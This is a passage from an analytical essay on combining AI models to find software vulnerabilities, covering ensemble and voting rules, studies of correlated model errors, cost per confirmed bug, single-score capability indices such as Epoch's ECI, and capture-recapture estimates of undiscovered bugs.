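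Keeping duplicate reports would also help. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) noted that curl receives duplicates because several people run the same tools. Duplicates are a nuisance for busy maintainers, but they are direct evidence of which bugs more than one person or tool can find. Crediting each vulnerability only to its first reporter discards that evidence, which makes the tools look more different than they are and would also inflate any estimate of undiscovered bugs that relies on overlap. The curl project has started to handle minor vulnerability reports in public, including all 45 from Anthropic's scanner, so outsiders can now check some of these overlaps.

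## Trials of combining models

Companies that run several models rarely publish what each one contributes, but researchers have tested combinations. The results depend a lot on how the models are combined, because some methods add findings and others only remove them.

### Ways to combine finders

The simplest method is the union rule, which keeps a finding if any model reports it. A voting rule keeps it only if enough models agree. The table applies both rules to one run of each model in the earlier four-bug example:

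| | One larger run | One smaller run | Union | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Bug 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Bug 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Bug 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Expected finds | 2.25 | 1.50 | 2.90 | 0.86 |

If a bug counts only when both models report it, the pair finds fewer bugs than the smaller model alone. This rule also discards almost every report of bug 4, which the smaller model was added to find.

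In return, voting can reduce false alarms, but only if the models raise different ones. Suppose the program also contains ten pieces of sound code that look dangerous, and each model wrongly reports three of them on average:

| | Real bugs | False alarms, if independent | Precision | False alarms, if always the same three | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 2.25 | 3 | 43% | 3 | 43% |
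| Union | 2.90 | 5.1 | 36% | 3 | 49% |
| Both must agree | 0.86 | 0.9 | 49% | 3 | 22% |

If the models raise the same false alarms, as they did on the repaired FreeBSD code in AISLE's tests, voting keeps those false alarms while removing real bugs.

Another method is to have one model check another's reports. *Project Glasswing* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) describes this at Cloudflare, where a second agent with a different model and prompt reviews each finding but can't add any of its own. This check can improve precision, but it can't recover a bug that the first model missed.

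A cascade has the same limit. It starts with a cheap, wide scan, and an expensive model then examines only what the scan flagged. If one run of the smaller model does the scanning in the four-bug example, the cascade finds at most 1.50 bugs on average. It finds only 0.86 if the larger model is no better at recognising a flagged bug than at finding it unaided. Five runs of the smaller model raise the maximum to 3.20. The first stage should therefore flag more candidates, even if more of them are false alarms. Cloudflare tunes its harnesses to over-report for this reason.

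Finally, two models can take turns within one agent, so that each continues the other's work. Unlike the other methods, this can solve a problem that neither model would solve alone.

### Trials that found gains

#### Ensembles trained on labelled code

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, trained five open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, to label functions as vulnerable or sound. They then tried three standard ways of building an ensemble:

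- Bagging trains several copies of one model on different random samples of the data, and the copies vote.
- Boosting trains copies one after another. Each new copy gives more weight to the examples that the previous one got wrong, and the more accurate copies get more say in the final vote.
- Stacking uses several different models, and trains a further small model to turn their predictions into one answer.

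Ensembles generally did better than single models, and boosting usually had the best average results. But on datasets with far more sound functions than vulnerable ones, boosting was the only one of the three methods that helped. This result is more relevant to everyday scanning because most real code is sound. A new version of stacking that also uses features of the code did better on such data than ordinary stacking.

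These results support combining classifiers, but they are weaker evidence for mixing different models. Bagging and boosting both use copies of a single model, so the most successful method gained from training the same model in different ways. Sun and colleagues also compared versions of StarCoder2 saved at different points in its training, and each version caught some flaws that the others missed. These approaches all need many labelled examples, which a team scanning its own code usually doesn't have.

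Models can also complement each other when they receive the same code in different forms. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) compares models given the raw code with models given a tree of its grammatical structure or a map of the paths through it. The models given raw code raised more false alarms but often caught flaws that the others missed. The comparison focuses on the half of the test set where the models disagreed most, so it exaggerates how often they differ.

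#### Ten models and a voting threshold

Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, combined ten older open models and varied how many had to agree. Each model saw faulty code from the Linux kernel and the repaired version of the same code. The table shows how many pieces of each kind some of the models judged correctly, along with the ensemble's results when 70% of the models had to agree:

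| Finder | Faulty code | Repaired code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 286 | 17 | 303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 273 | 35 | 308 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 146 | 174 | 320 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88 | 210 | 298 |
| Ensemble of ten | 179 | 136 | 315 |

The small Llama 3 model caught more than three times as many flaws as the large one, but it also called nearly all of the repaired code vulnerable. The two models made about the same number of correct judgements in total, so they differ mainly in how readily they call code vulnerable. The ensemble falls between them, catching fewer flaws than seven of the ten models but recognising more repaired code than seven of them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leads to more missed bugs.

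In Zibaeirad's main result, an ensemble that required 60% of its models to agree was 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the average model. This is a weak comparison because the average model was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. On flaws that span several files, the ensemble had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 67.2%, compared with 62.5% for the best single model, but a program that called everything vulnerable would score 66.7%. On the simpler flaws, the best single model had a higher F1 score than the ensemble.

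The headline result, which comes from the tests that named the type of flaw, is also hard to reconcile with the figures at 70% agreement. At that threshold, the ensemble judged 292 pieces of code correctly in those tests, while the ten models averaged 301. For the headline result to hold, lowering the threshold by one vote would have to turn that small deficit into a lead of ten points or more.

#### Two reviews by the same model or by different ones

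Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a test much closer to the fair one, giving each option the same number of reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 Korean-language pieces under review, which were code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, most of them unrelated to security.

Two separate reviews by Opus found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gain. However, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together, so much of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where all the reviews worked, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

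Song's figures suggest that the models have different blind spots. On average, two Opus reviews shared 52% of their combined finds and two GPT-5.4 reviews shared 59%, but an Opus review and a GPT-5.4 review shared only 46%. Some of that gap may be because GPT-5.4 also saw the original request in these reviews and Opus didn't. Opus had the better F1 score on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials.

A program checked which errors each review had found, and it could count an error as found if a comment was on the right line but described a different problem. It also matched keywords against Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English. This mismatch could have lowered the scores of two Opus reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightest reviewer, found the fewest errors per review of the three outside models, and Song advises against using a lightweight model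 as the second reviewer.

#### Models that take turns

XBOW, which sells an automated security tester for websites, reported in 2025 that switching between models during a task improved results. In its *Agents Built From Alloys*, an agent has to show that a given part of a web application has a given kind of flaw. At each step, the harness randomly picks one of two models to decide what to do next. The models share a single conversation, and each treats all the earlier steps as its own.

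| Two agents | Tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Two agents that alternate between the models | 68.8% |

Running the two models separately was no better than running the stronger one twice, but the models solved many more tasks when they took turns. XBOW suggests this is because a task may need several good ideas, some of which come more easily to one model and some to the other. That is plausible for long searches, but taking turns wouldn't help with a bug that a model can recognise in one step.

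Combining two models from the same maker did no better than the average of the two, and adding a much weaker model could make the agent worse. These models are long out of date, so the percentages matter less now than the idea.

### Trials that found little

#### Fourteen models repairing the same flaws

In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) asked 14 models to repair 15 real flaws in Java code and 41 artificial variants of them. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and a repair counted if it passed tests that had failed on the faulty code.

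The models mostly repaired the same flaws. Only two of the 56 flaws were repaired by just one model. Garg and Degiovanni conclude that an ensemble would add little to the best single model.

That conclusion is reasonable for these models, but counting flaws that only one model repaired understates what a combination can add. Between them, the models repaired 18 of the flaws, while the two best models repaired 14 each. Combining either of those two with the other 13 models added four repairs, an increase of 29%. But the other 13 models also had 13 more attempts per flaw, and Garg and Degiovanni didn't test how many more flaws the best model would have repaired with extra attempts.

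Some of the shared failures came from the set-up. One repair needed a change to the function and a newer version of a library, but the models saw only the function, so adding more models could not have helped. The 41 variants are also not independent tests, since 17 of them came from two original flaws, and no model repaired any of those 17.

#### A second code reviewer

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score, ahead of the larger Sonnet 4.6. They then paired Haiku's findings with those of each other model and concluded that this made the results worse, because the second model added false alarms and few new bugs. One of the three authors works for VibeOps, which runs an AI code-review service.

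The table can't be right as printed. It gives Haiku a recall of 0.293 alone and 0.226 when combined with Sonnet, but adding findings can't reduce the number of bugs found. Swapping the precision and recall columns doesn't solve the problem, because the pair would then need to have made about 970 reports, and the two models made only 321.

The more likely explanation is that the table mixes two ways of counting. Elsewhere, Kumar and colleagues break down Haiku's results by programming language, and those figures add up to 61 real bugs found, 29 false alarms and about 349 known bugs. All four combined results fit that count to three decimal places. On the same basis, each second model changes Haiku's results as follows:

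| | New real bugs | New false alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | – | – | 0.175 | 0.278 |
| With Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 18 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| With GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 16 | 0.223 | 0.331 |
| With MiniMax M2.7 | 14 | 9 | 0.215 | 0.325 |
| With GLM-5 Turbo | 7 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.304 |

If this reconstruction is correct, the data contradict the conclusion. Adding a second model improved both recall and F1 in every case, and at least half of each added model's new reports were real bugs. But Kumar and colleagues didn't combine two runs of Haiku, so the figures can't show whether adding a different model was better than adding another run. The figures also come mostly from the planted bugs, since Haiku's F1 score was only 0.066 on the real changes.

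#### Four roles for one model

Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, built an ensemble from four agents that look at security, correctness, performance and style. Those that need a language model all use Claude Opus 4.5. Rajan tested it on 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 repaired ones:

| Rule | Vulnerable code flagged | Repaired code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Union of the security and correctness agents | 82.7% | 85.0% |
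| Weighted vote of all four agents | 37.7% | 35.3% |

Rajan emphasises the 82.7% recall, which was higher than that of any earlier system on the same benchmark. But under the union rule the ensemble flagged repaired code slightly more often than vulnerable code. Its precision was 48.8%, compared with 49.5% for flagging every sample. With the weighted vote, the ensemble flagged much less code but was hardly better at distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code. If the individual finders can't make that distinction, changing the combination rule mainly changes how much they report.

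### Shared mistakes

Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

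Newer work confirms that the problem is widespread:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
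- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

The evidence on whether models from the same maker are more alike is less consistent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports strong correlations among 15 small models' estimates of unknown quantities, but no clear difference in correlation between models of the same family and models of different families. Using models from several companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

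The Colombian law test also shows why voting can be the wrong way to combine good models. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. With legal questions, there is no easy way to tell which of the 15 answers is correct. A bug report is often easier to check, for example with a test program that triggers the flaw, so a team can keep a correct report that only one model made. Multiple-choice results may therefore make combinations look less useful than they are for finding bugs.

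Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked at 18 models' attempts at 63 hard programming problems where this kind of checking is possible. The best model solved 52, other models solved six of the remaining 11, and no model solved the last five. The best model might also have solved some of those six on a second attempt.

In Chen's other tests, a majority vote of three models usually did worse than the best of the three. But when the models were similar in quality, combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. This fits the theory for finders of similar strength. On mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

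Chen also shows that comparing models two at a time can't reveal how often all of them fail. If three models each miss half of the bugs, and any two of them both miss a quarter, then all three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no bug that all three miss. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses pairwise correlations to choose the members of an ensemble, with a standard statistical model of how errors correlate. When Chen applied a statistical model of this type to 67 language models, it predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of a set of mathematics problems, but the true figure was 5.2%. It is safer to measure directly what a group of finders has found.

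Bug finding shows some of the same dependence. In Song's test, Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96. In Kumar and colleagues' test, none of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 changes.

Shared mistakes are a good reason to include a finder or checker that isn't a language model, as Google does with Fuzzilli on V8. In *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of models that write code. Adding CodeQL, which analyses code by fixed rules, improved security by up to 47.3% over single models, compared with at most 22.3% for teams of models alone. However, CodeQL also scored the final code, so code that had already passed it had an advantage.

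### The cost of matching and checking

A second model's new findings are useful only after someone has separated them from the duplicates and false alarms. Comparing every pair of reports quickly becomes impractical, since the 446 findings from Echo's three models make 99,235 pairs. Most systems therefore narrow the comparison first. Kumar and colleagues automatically accept a match if two reports have the same file and problem type and their line numbers are within five of each other. They send doubtful cases, about 30% of the findings, to a judge model.

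Checking costs more, because each report may need a test program or an engineer's time. A useful measure that includes this is:

cost per new confirmed bug = (cost of the run + new reports × cost of checking one) ÷ new confirmed bugs

Rajan's system cost $0.46 per sample, so scanning 10,000 functions would cost $4,600. If it raised false alarms on only a tenth of them, checking the alarms at $50 each would cost more than ten times as much as the scan.

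A stronger model can save money at this stage even if it finds the same bugs. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's reports were less hedged and had clearer steps for reproducing the bugs, so deciding whether to fix or dismiss them took less work.

### Spending a fixed budget

A team can decide which finders to run by measuring what each one adds to those it already has. A finder here is a model with a particular prompt and harness, so the same model with a new prompt is a different finder.

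1. Choose a representative part of the code, and don't fix any bugs in it until the test is over.
2. Run every candidate several times on that version.
3. Match the reports to root causes and check each one once, without telling the reviewers which model made it.
4. For each candidate, calculate how many new confirmed bugs one more run adds per $1,000, including the cost of checking.
5. Add the run with the highest figure, then recalculate the others, because some of their finds are no longer new.
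6. Stop when the best remaining figure falls below a value set in advance.

In the invented example below, a run of the larger model costs $100, a run of the smaller one costs $10, and checking a report costs $50. The team has decided to stop when spending $1,000 yields fewer than three new bugs.

| Round | Next run | New reports | Confirmed | Total cost | New bugs per $1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
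| 1 | Larger | 20 | 12 | $1,100 | 10.9 | Add |
| 1 | Smaller | 30 | 9 | $1,510 | 6.0 | |
| 2 | Larger | 8 | 3 | $500 | 6.0 | Add |
| 2 | Smaller | 22 | 5 | $1,110 | 4.5 | |
| 3 | Larger | 6 | 1 | $400 | 2.5 | |
| 3 | Smaller | 20 | 4 | $1,010 | 4.0 | Add |
| 4 | Larger | 6 | 1 | $400 | 2.5 | Stop |
| 4 | Smaller | 12 | 1 | $610 | 1.6 | Stop |

The team ends up with two larger runs and one smaller run, which find 19 bugs for $2,610. If it had counted only the price of the scans, the smaller model would have looked far better in the first round, with 9 bugs for $10 against 12 for $100.

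Numbers this small are unreliable, since one extra bug in round 3 would have made the larger model the better choice. Averaging over several runs helps, as does choosing the finders on one part of the code and confirming the choice on another, because a finder can do best on a small test by chance. A team that cares mainly about serious flaws should also give those flaws more weight, using severity ratings from its reviewers rather than from the models.

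Run length is also worth testing. Ziegler, of XBOW, told CyberScoop that cheaper models given more time can now overtake the big frontier model, although six months earlier an open-source model would have got lost on a long task. The team should therefore repeat the pilot when new models appear. A price cut alone may change little. If the smaller model became free, its figure in round 3 would still round to 4.0, but halving its false reports would raise it to 6.6.

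## Scoring a model whose abilities are uneven

A team that has tried several models on its own code knows what each one adds to the others. Most people choosing a model have only its average score across many tasks. These scores predict a lot, but they rely on an assumption that fails when a model's abilities are uneven.

### What one score assumes

Item response theory gives each AI model one number for its ability and each task one number for its difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, only the gap between the two numbers matters:

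chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the Rasch model, an AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Each task is equally difficult for every AI model, so a more able AI model has a better chance on every task. If the Rasch model holds, an AI model's total score contains all the information its answers provide about its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, gives this as one reason for the Rasch model's special status.

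For bugs, this assumption means the stronger model is at least as likely as the weaker one to find any given bug. Running the stronger model twice would therefore find at least as many bugs, on average, as running each model once.

The earlier four-bug example breaks this assumption, because the smaller model is better at finding bug 4. The Rasch model can still fit the example in the usual way, which makes the predicted totals for each AI model and each bug match the real ones:

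| | Larger model, true chance | Larger model, predicted | Smaller model, true chance | Smaller model, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Bug 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Bug 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Bug 4 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Expected finds | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The fit gets both totals exactly right but ranks the models in the wrong order on bug 4. It would also lead someone to choose the wrong runs. It predicts 3.08 finds from two runs of the larger model and 2.76 from one run of each model, but the true figures are 2.80 and 2.90.

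### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses a version of this formula to combine results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Whatever the slopes, the model with the higher ECI has the higher expected score on every benchmark.

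Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. Each model's ECI comes with a 90% interval that covers the uncertainty about its single capability number, not how much its ability varies from task to task.

Ho, Denain and colleagues describe how the index works in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't cleanly capture a model's abilities. They used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions often aren't available, so the index contains no information about which questions a model got right. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index also takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, which makes its inputs optimistic.

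#### The cyber version

The general index includes almost no security tests. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI creates the Cyber ECI by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitting the index. It then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cybersecurity results alone. Epoch AI scales these results to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models are improving faster at security than at other things.

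A high Cyber ECI isn't necessarily evidence that a model is good at finding bugs. The first version, from June 2026, used about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measured how well models build working attacks. The best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years are now nearly maxed out within months.

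### What one number predicts

There is a good case for giving a model a single score, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. For benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% for a different set.

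A single score can also predict results that weren't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues' capability scores closely tracked a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85.

Models that score higher also tend to find more bugs. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had two models search 431 open-source projects for unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5, which scored higher on their benchmark, found 22, and the older GPT-4.1 found 7.

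However, the correlations are probably weaker among the models that a security team would choose between. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. A team choosing a bug finder usually compares models released within a few months of each other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a smaller pattern that the main factor misses, in which a model is good at working as an agent but poor at vision and mathematics. The models that fit it best were all versions of Claude. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it is consistent with Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Scores may rise together because models have one underlying ability, or because their makers are working on many separate skills at once. If the second explanation is right, a rising score doesn't imply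 progress on a kind of bug that nobody trained the model to find.

### What the totals leave out

Suppose one model finds 60 of 100 bugs and another finds 50. The number of bugs found by both may be anywhere from 10 to 50, so together the models may find anywhere from 60 to 100. Their totals can't narrow this range, even if they predict each model's results on other benchmarks well.

An average can also be far from a model's result on most types of bug. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Opus 4.6 at the medium setting found 57% of the listed flaws. It found every case of ten of the 17 types listed and none of four others, and its result was close to 57% for only two types. These figures measure agreement with Snyk's own scanner, but an average would hide the same spread on a better list.

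Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on part of a benchmark. For example, *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports that on physics questions about quantum mechanics, Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.5% and the larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.8%. Those percentages match 13 and 8 correct answers out of 23. If there were only 23 questions, the difference could easily be luck, so scores for smaller categories are useful only if each category has enough questions.

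### Semgrep's access-control benchmark

Mythos shows how much a model's rank can depend on the measure. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on insecure direct object references, which are access-control flaws that let a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier, such as an invoice number. Semgrep's list had 275 human-reviewed entries from four codebases, of which 144 were real flaws.

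Mythos found 20 of the 144. Semgrep ranked it 5th of 17 configurations on precision and 15th on recall. These are some of the results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | $9.38 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | not published |
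| GLM 5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best precision and the worst recall of all the configurations. A team with little time to check reports might prefer it, but a team that needs to find as many flaws as possible would not.

The models also rank differently here than on Conduit. GLM-5.3 found the most vulnerabilities on Conduit, well ahead of Opus 5, but here Opus 5 had more than three times GLM-5.3's recall. A single score for each model could not predict both results. However, the studies used different harnesses, so the models may not be the only cause of the reversal.

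Mythos's low rank is less certain than it looks. The model was available only in Anthropic's own security harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw, while the benchmark counted just one. Semgrep also used an AI judge to match Mythos's reports to the list, but used fixed rules for the other models' reports. Semgrep says the choice of matching rule changed its results enough that it is rerunning the tests.

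The recall figures may not be comparable either. Several of them can't be shares of 144, because that would require finding a fraction of a flaw. The precision and recall of nine of the other configurations fit a list of 119 flaws instead. GLM 5.2's cost of $0.23 per real flaw also implies that it found 19 flaws, which is 16.0% of 119. So GLM 5.2, which Semgrep says was more thorough than Mythos, may have found 19 flaws to Mythos's 20. If all of Mythos's finds were on the shorter list, its recall would be 16.8% and it would rank about 12th.

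Semgrep concludes that the harness mattered more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, apparently from about 11% to 72%, while the best and worst models in the main comparison differed by a factor of 5.7. These factors are close, and one of the harnesses was Semgrep's own product. Still, recall varied so much across harnesses that a score measures the model and harness together.

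Semgrep doesn't publish which flaws each model found. Opus 5 may have found all of the 20 flaws Mythos found or very few of them, so even this detailed comparison can't show whether the models complement each other.

### Similar totals on CyberGym

Wang and colleagues looked at what several finders solve together. Their benchmark, CyberGym, has 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 projects. An agent receives the faulty code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one.

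Four agent programs that all used GPT-4.1 had similar success rates, and the one whose exact figure can be worked out solved 9.4% of the tasks. But 18.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the four, nearly double the best individual result. In a separate test of 11 models, the best solved 17.9% and all of them together solved 27.2%.

People often have these results in mind when they say that agents with similar scores have different strengths. The agents did solve different tasks, but chance could explain that. Suppose four identical agents each had a 47% chance of solving each task in one fifth of the set, and no chance on the rest. On average, each would solve 9.4% of the tasks, and together they would solve 18.4%. Running one agent four times would have shown how much of the gain came from using different agents.

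Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially maxed out, so the scores are now only of historical interest. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities and covers finding a vulnerability, writing an input that triggers a crash, and fixing the vulnerability.

### What a recall figure depends on

On a live project, recall can only be measured against known bugs, as with GLM-5.3's 60% on Conduit. If a model has found 60 of 90 known bugs, its recall is 67%. If another finder then reports 30 new ones, the model's recall drops to 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

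Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that benchmarks built around one known bug may ignore any other real bug that a model finds. CyberGym's agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the repaired version, so none counted as a success. Wang and colleagues examined these inputs and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete repairs, so an agent could have received no credit for a discovery more valuable than the task.

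Testing on files with only one known flaw can also make recall look too high. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) varied the number of flaws in each file. In C code, Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the flaws when each file had one and 15% when each had nine. That is about 1.3 of the nine, so it nearly stopped after finding one. Llama 3.3 70B's recall fell from 94% to 46%. These models are old, but the result is a reason to test new ones on files with several flaws.

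Models may also remember public bugs from their training data. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on bugs made public before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no significant difference for any of them. But GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the earlier bugs and 5.6% of the later ones. With only 142 later bugs, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

A score from one run in one setting can be far below what a model can do. On a subset of CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Another model, o4-mini, scored low in part because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

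### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many bugs are in a program. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. They then use the share of marked fish in a second catch to estimate how much of the population they caught the first time.

Suppose that one finder reports 60 bugs, another reports 50, and 20 are the same. The first finder caught 20 of the second finder's 50, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all the bugs, there must be 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. In general:

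estimated total = (first finder's bugs × second finder's bugs) ÷ shared bugs

The two finders have reported 90 different bugs, so an estimated 60 remain unseen. Chapman's version corrects for small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 147 bugs here.

The estimate is right only if finding a bug with one finder makes it neither more nor less likely that the other will find it. The table shows three programs that would all produce the same reports of 60, 50 and 20:

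| Program | True total | Truly unseen | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finders miss bugs independently | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, plus 150 bugs that neither can find | 300 | 210 | 60 |
| Each finder is good at a different kind of bug | 100 | 10 | 60 |

In the second program, the estimate leaves out the bugs that neither finder can detect. The third program has 50 memory errors and 50 logic bugs. The first finder reports 40 of the memory errors and 20 of the logic bugs, while the second reports all the logic bugs and no memory errors. They find few of the same bugs because they are good at different things, so the formula greatly overestimates how many bugs remain.

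In the terms of the theory section, the estimate is too low when the covariance is positive and too high when it is negative.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a real case of the second error from outside security. One method searched a text for citations by label, and another searched for citations by name. Writers normally use only one of the two, so the methods found few of the same citations, which pushed the estimate up.

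For AI models, I expect the estimate to be too low more often, since earlier sections found that models tend to miss the same hard problems. The search of 431 projects by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fits this. GPT-4.1 found 7 vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found, so the estimated total is 36 to 39. But the two models had already found 25, and CyberGym's benchmark runs had found nine others in software from the same source. I doubt that hundreds of large projects contained only a few more.

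The reports alone can't show how wrong an estimate is. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a related method, which estimates the number of actions AI agents took from three incomplete logs, in cases where the true number was known. In simulations where records went missing at random, about 95% of the method's intervals contained the true number. Theodoro then made the other logs lose more of the actions that one log couldn't record. When the extra loss was a fifth, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, although they were barely wider than before.

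Several practical mistakes can also distort the result:

- If reviewers fail to recognise five of the 20 shared bugs, the estimate rises from 150 to 200.
- If developers fix the first finder's bugs before the second one scans, there are no shared bugs and the formula gives no answer.
- The way of measuring overlap matters, as the two very different figures for V8 showed.

More finders help, though they can't reveal a blind spot that all of them share. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that human inspections need at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate. With several finders, the method can also allow for some bugs being harder to find than others, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions that do this. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't safe to stop just because the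 estimate is low.

### What to report instead

A study of bug finders should publish these results alongside any overall score:

| Result | What readers learn | What they also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Each bug, found or missed in each run | Which bugs a model finds, and how reliably | The bug's class, severity and root cause |
| Coverage against cost | What more spending would buy | The cost of checking reports |
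| Unique confirmed finds | What nobody else in the test found | The other models, and how many runs each had |
| Contribution to a stated ensemble | How much coverage falls without the model | What another run of the best member would add |

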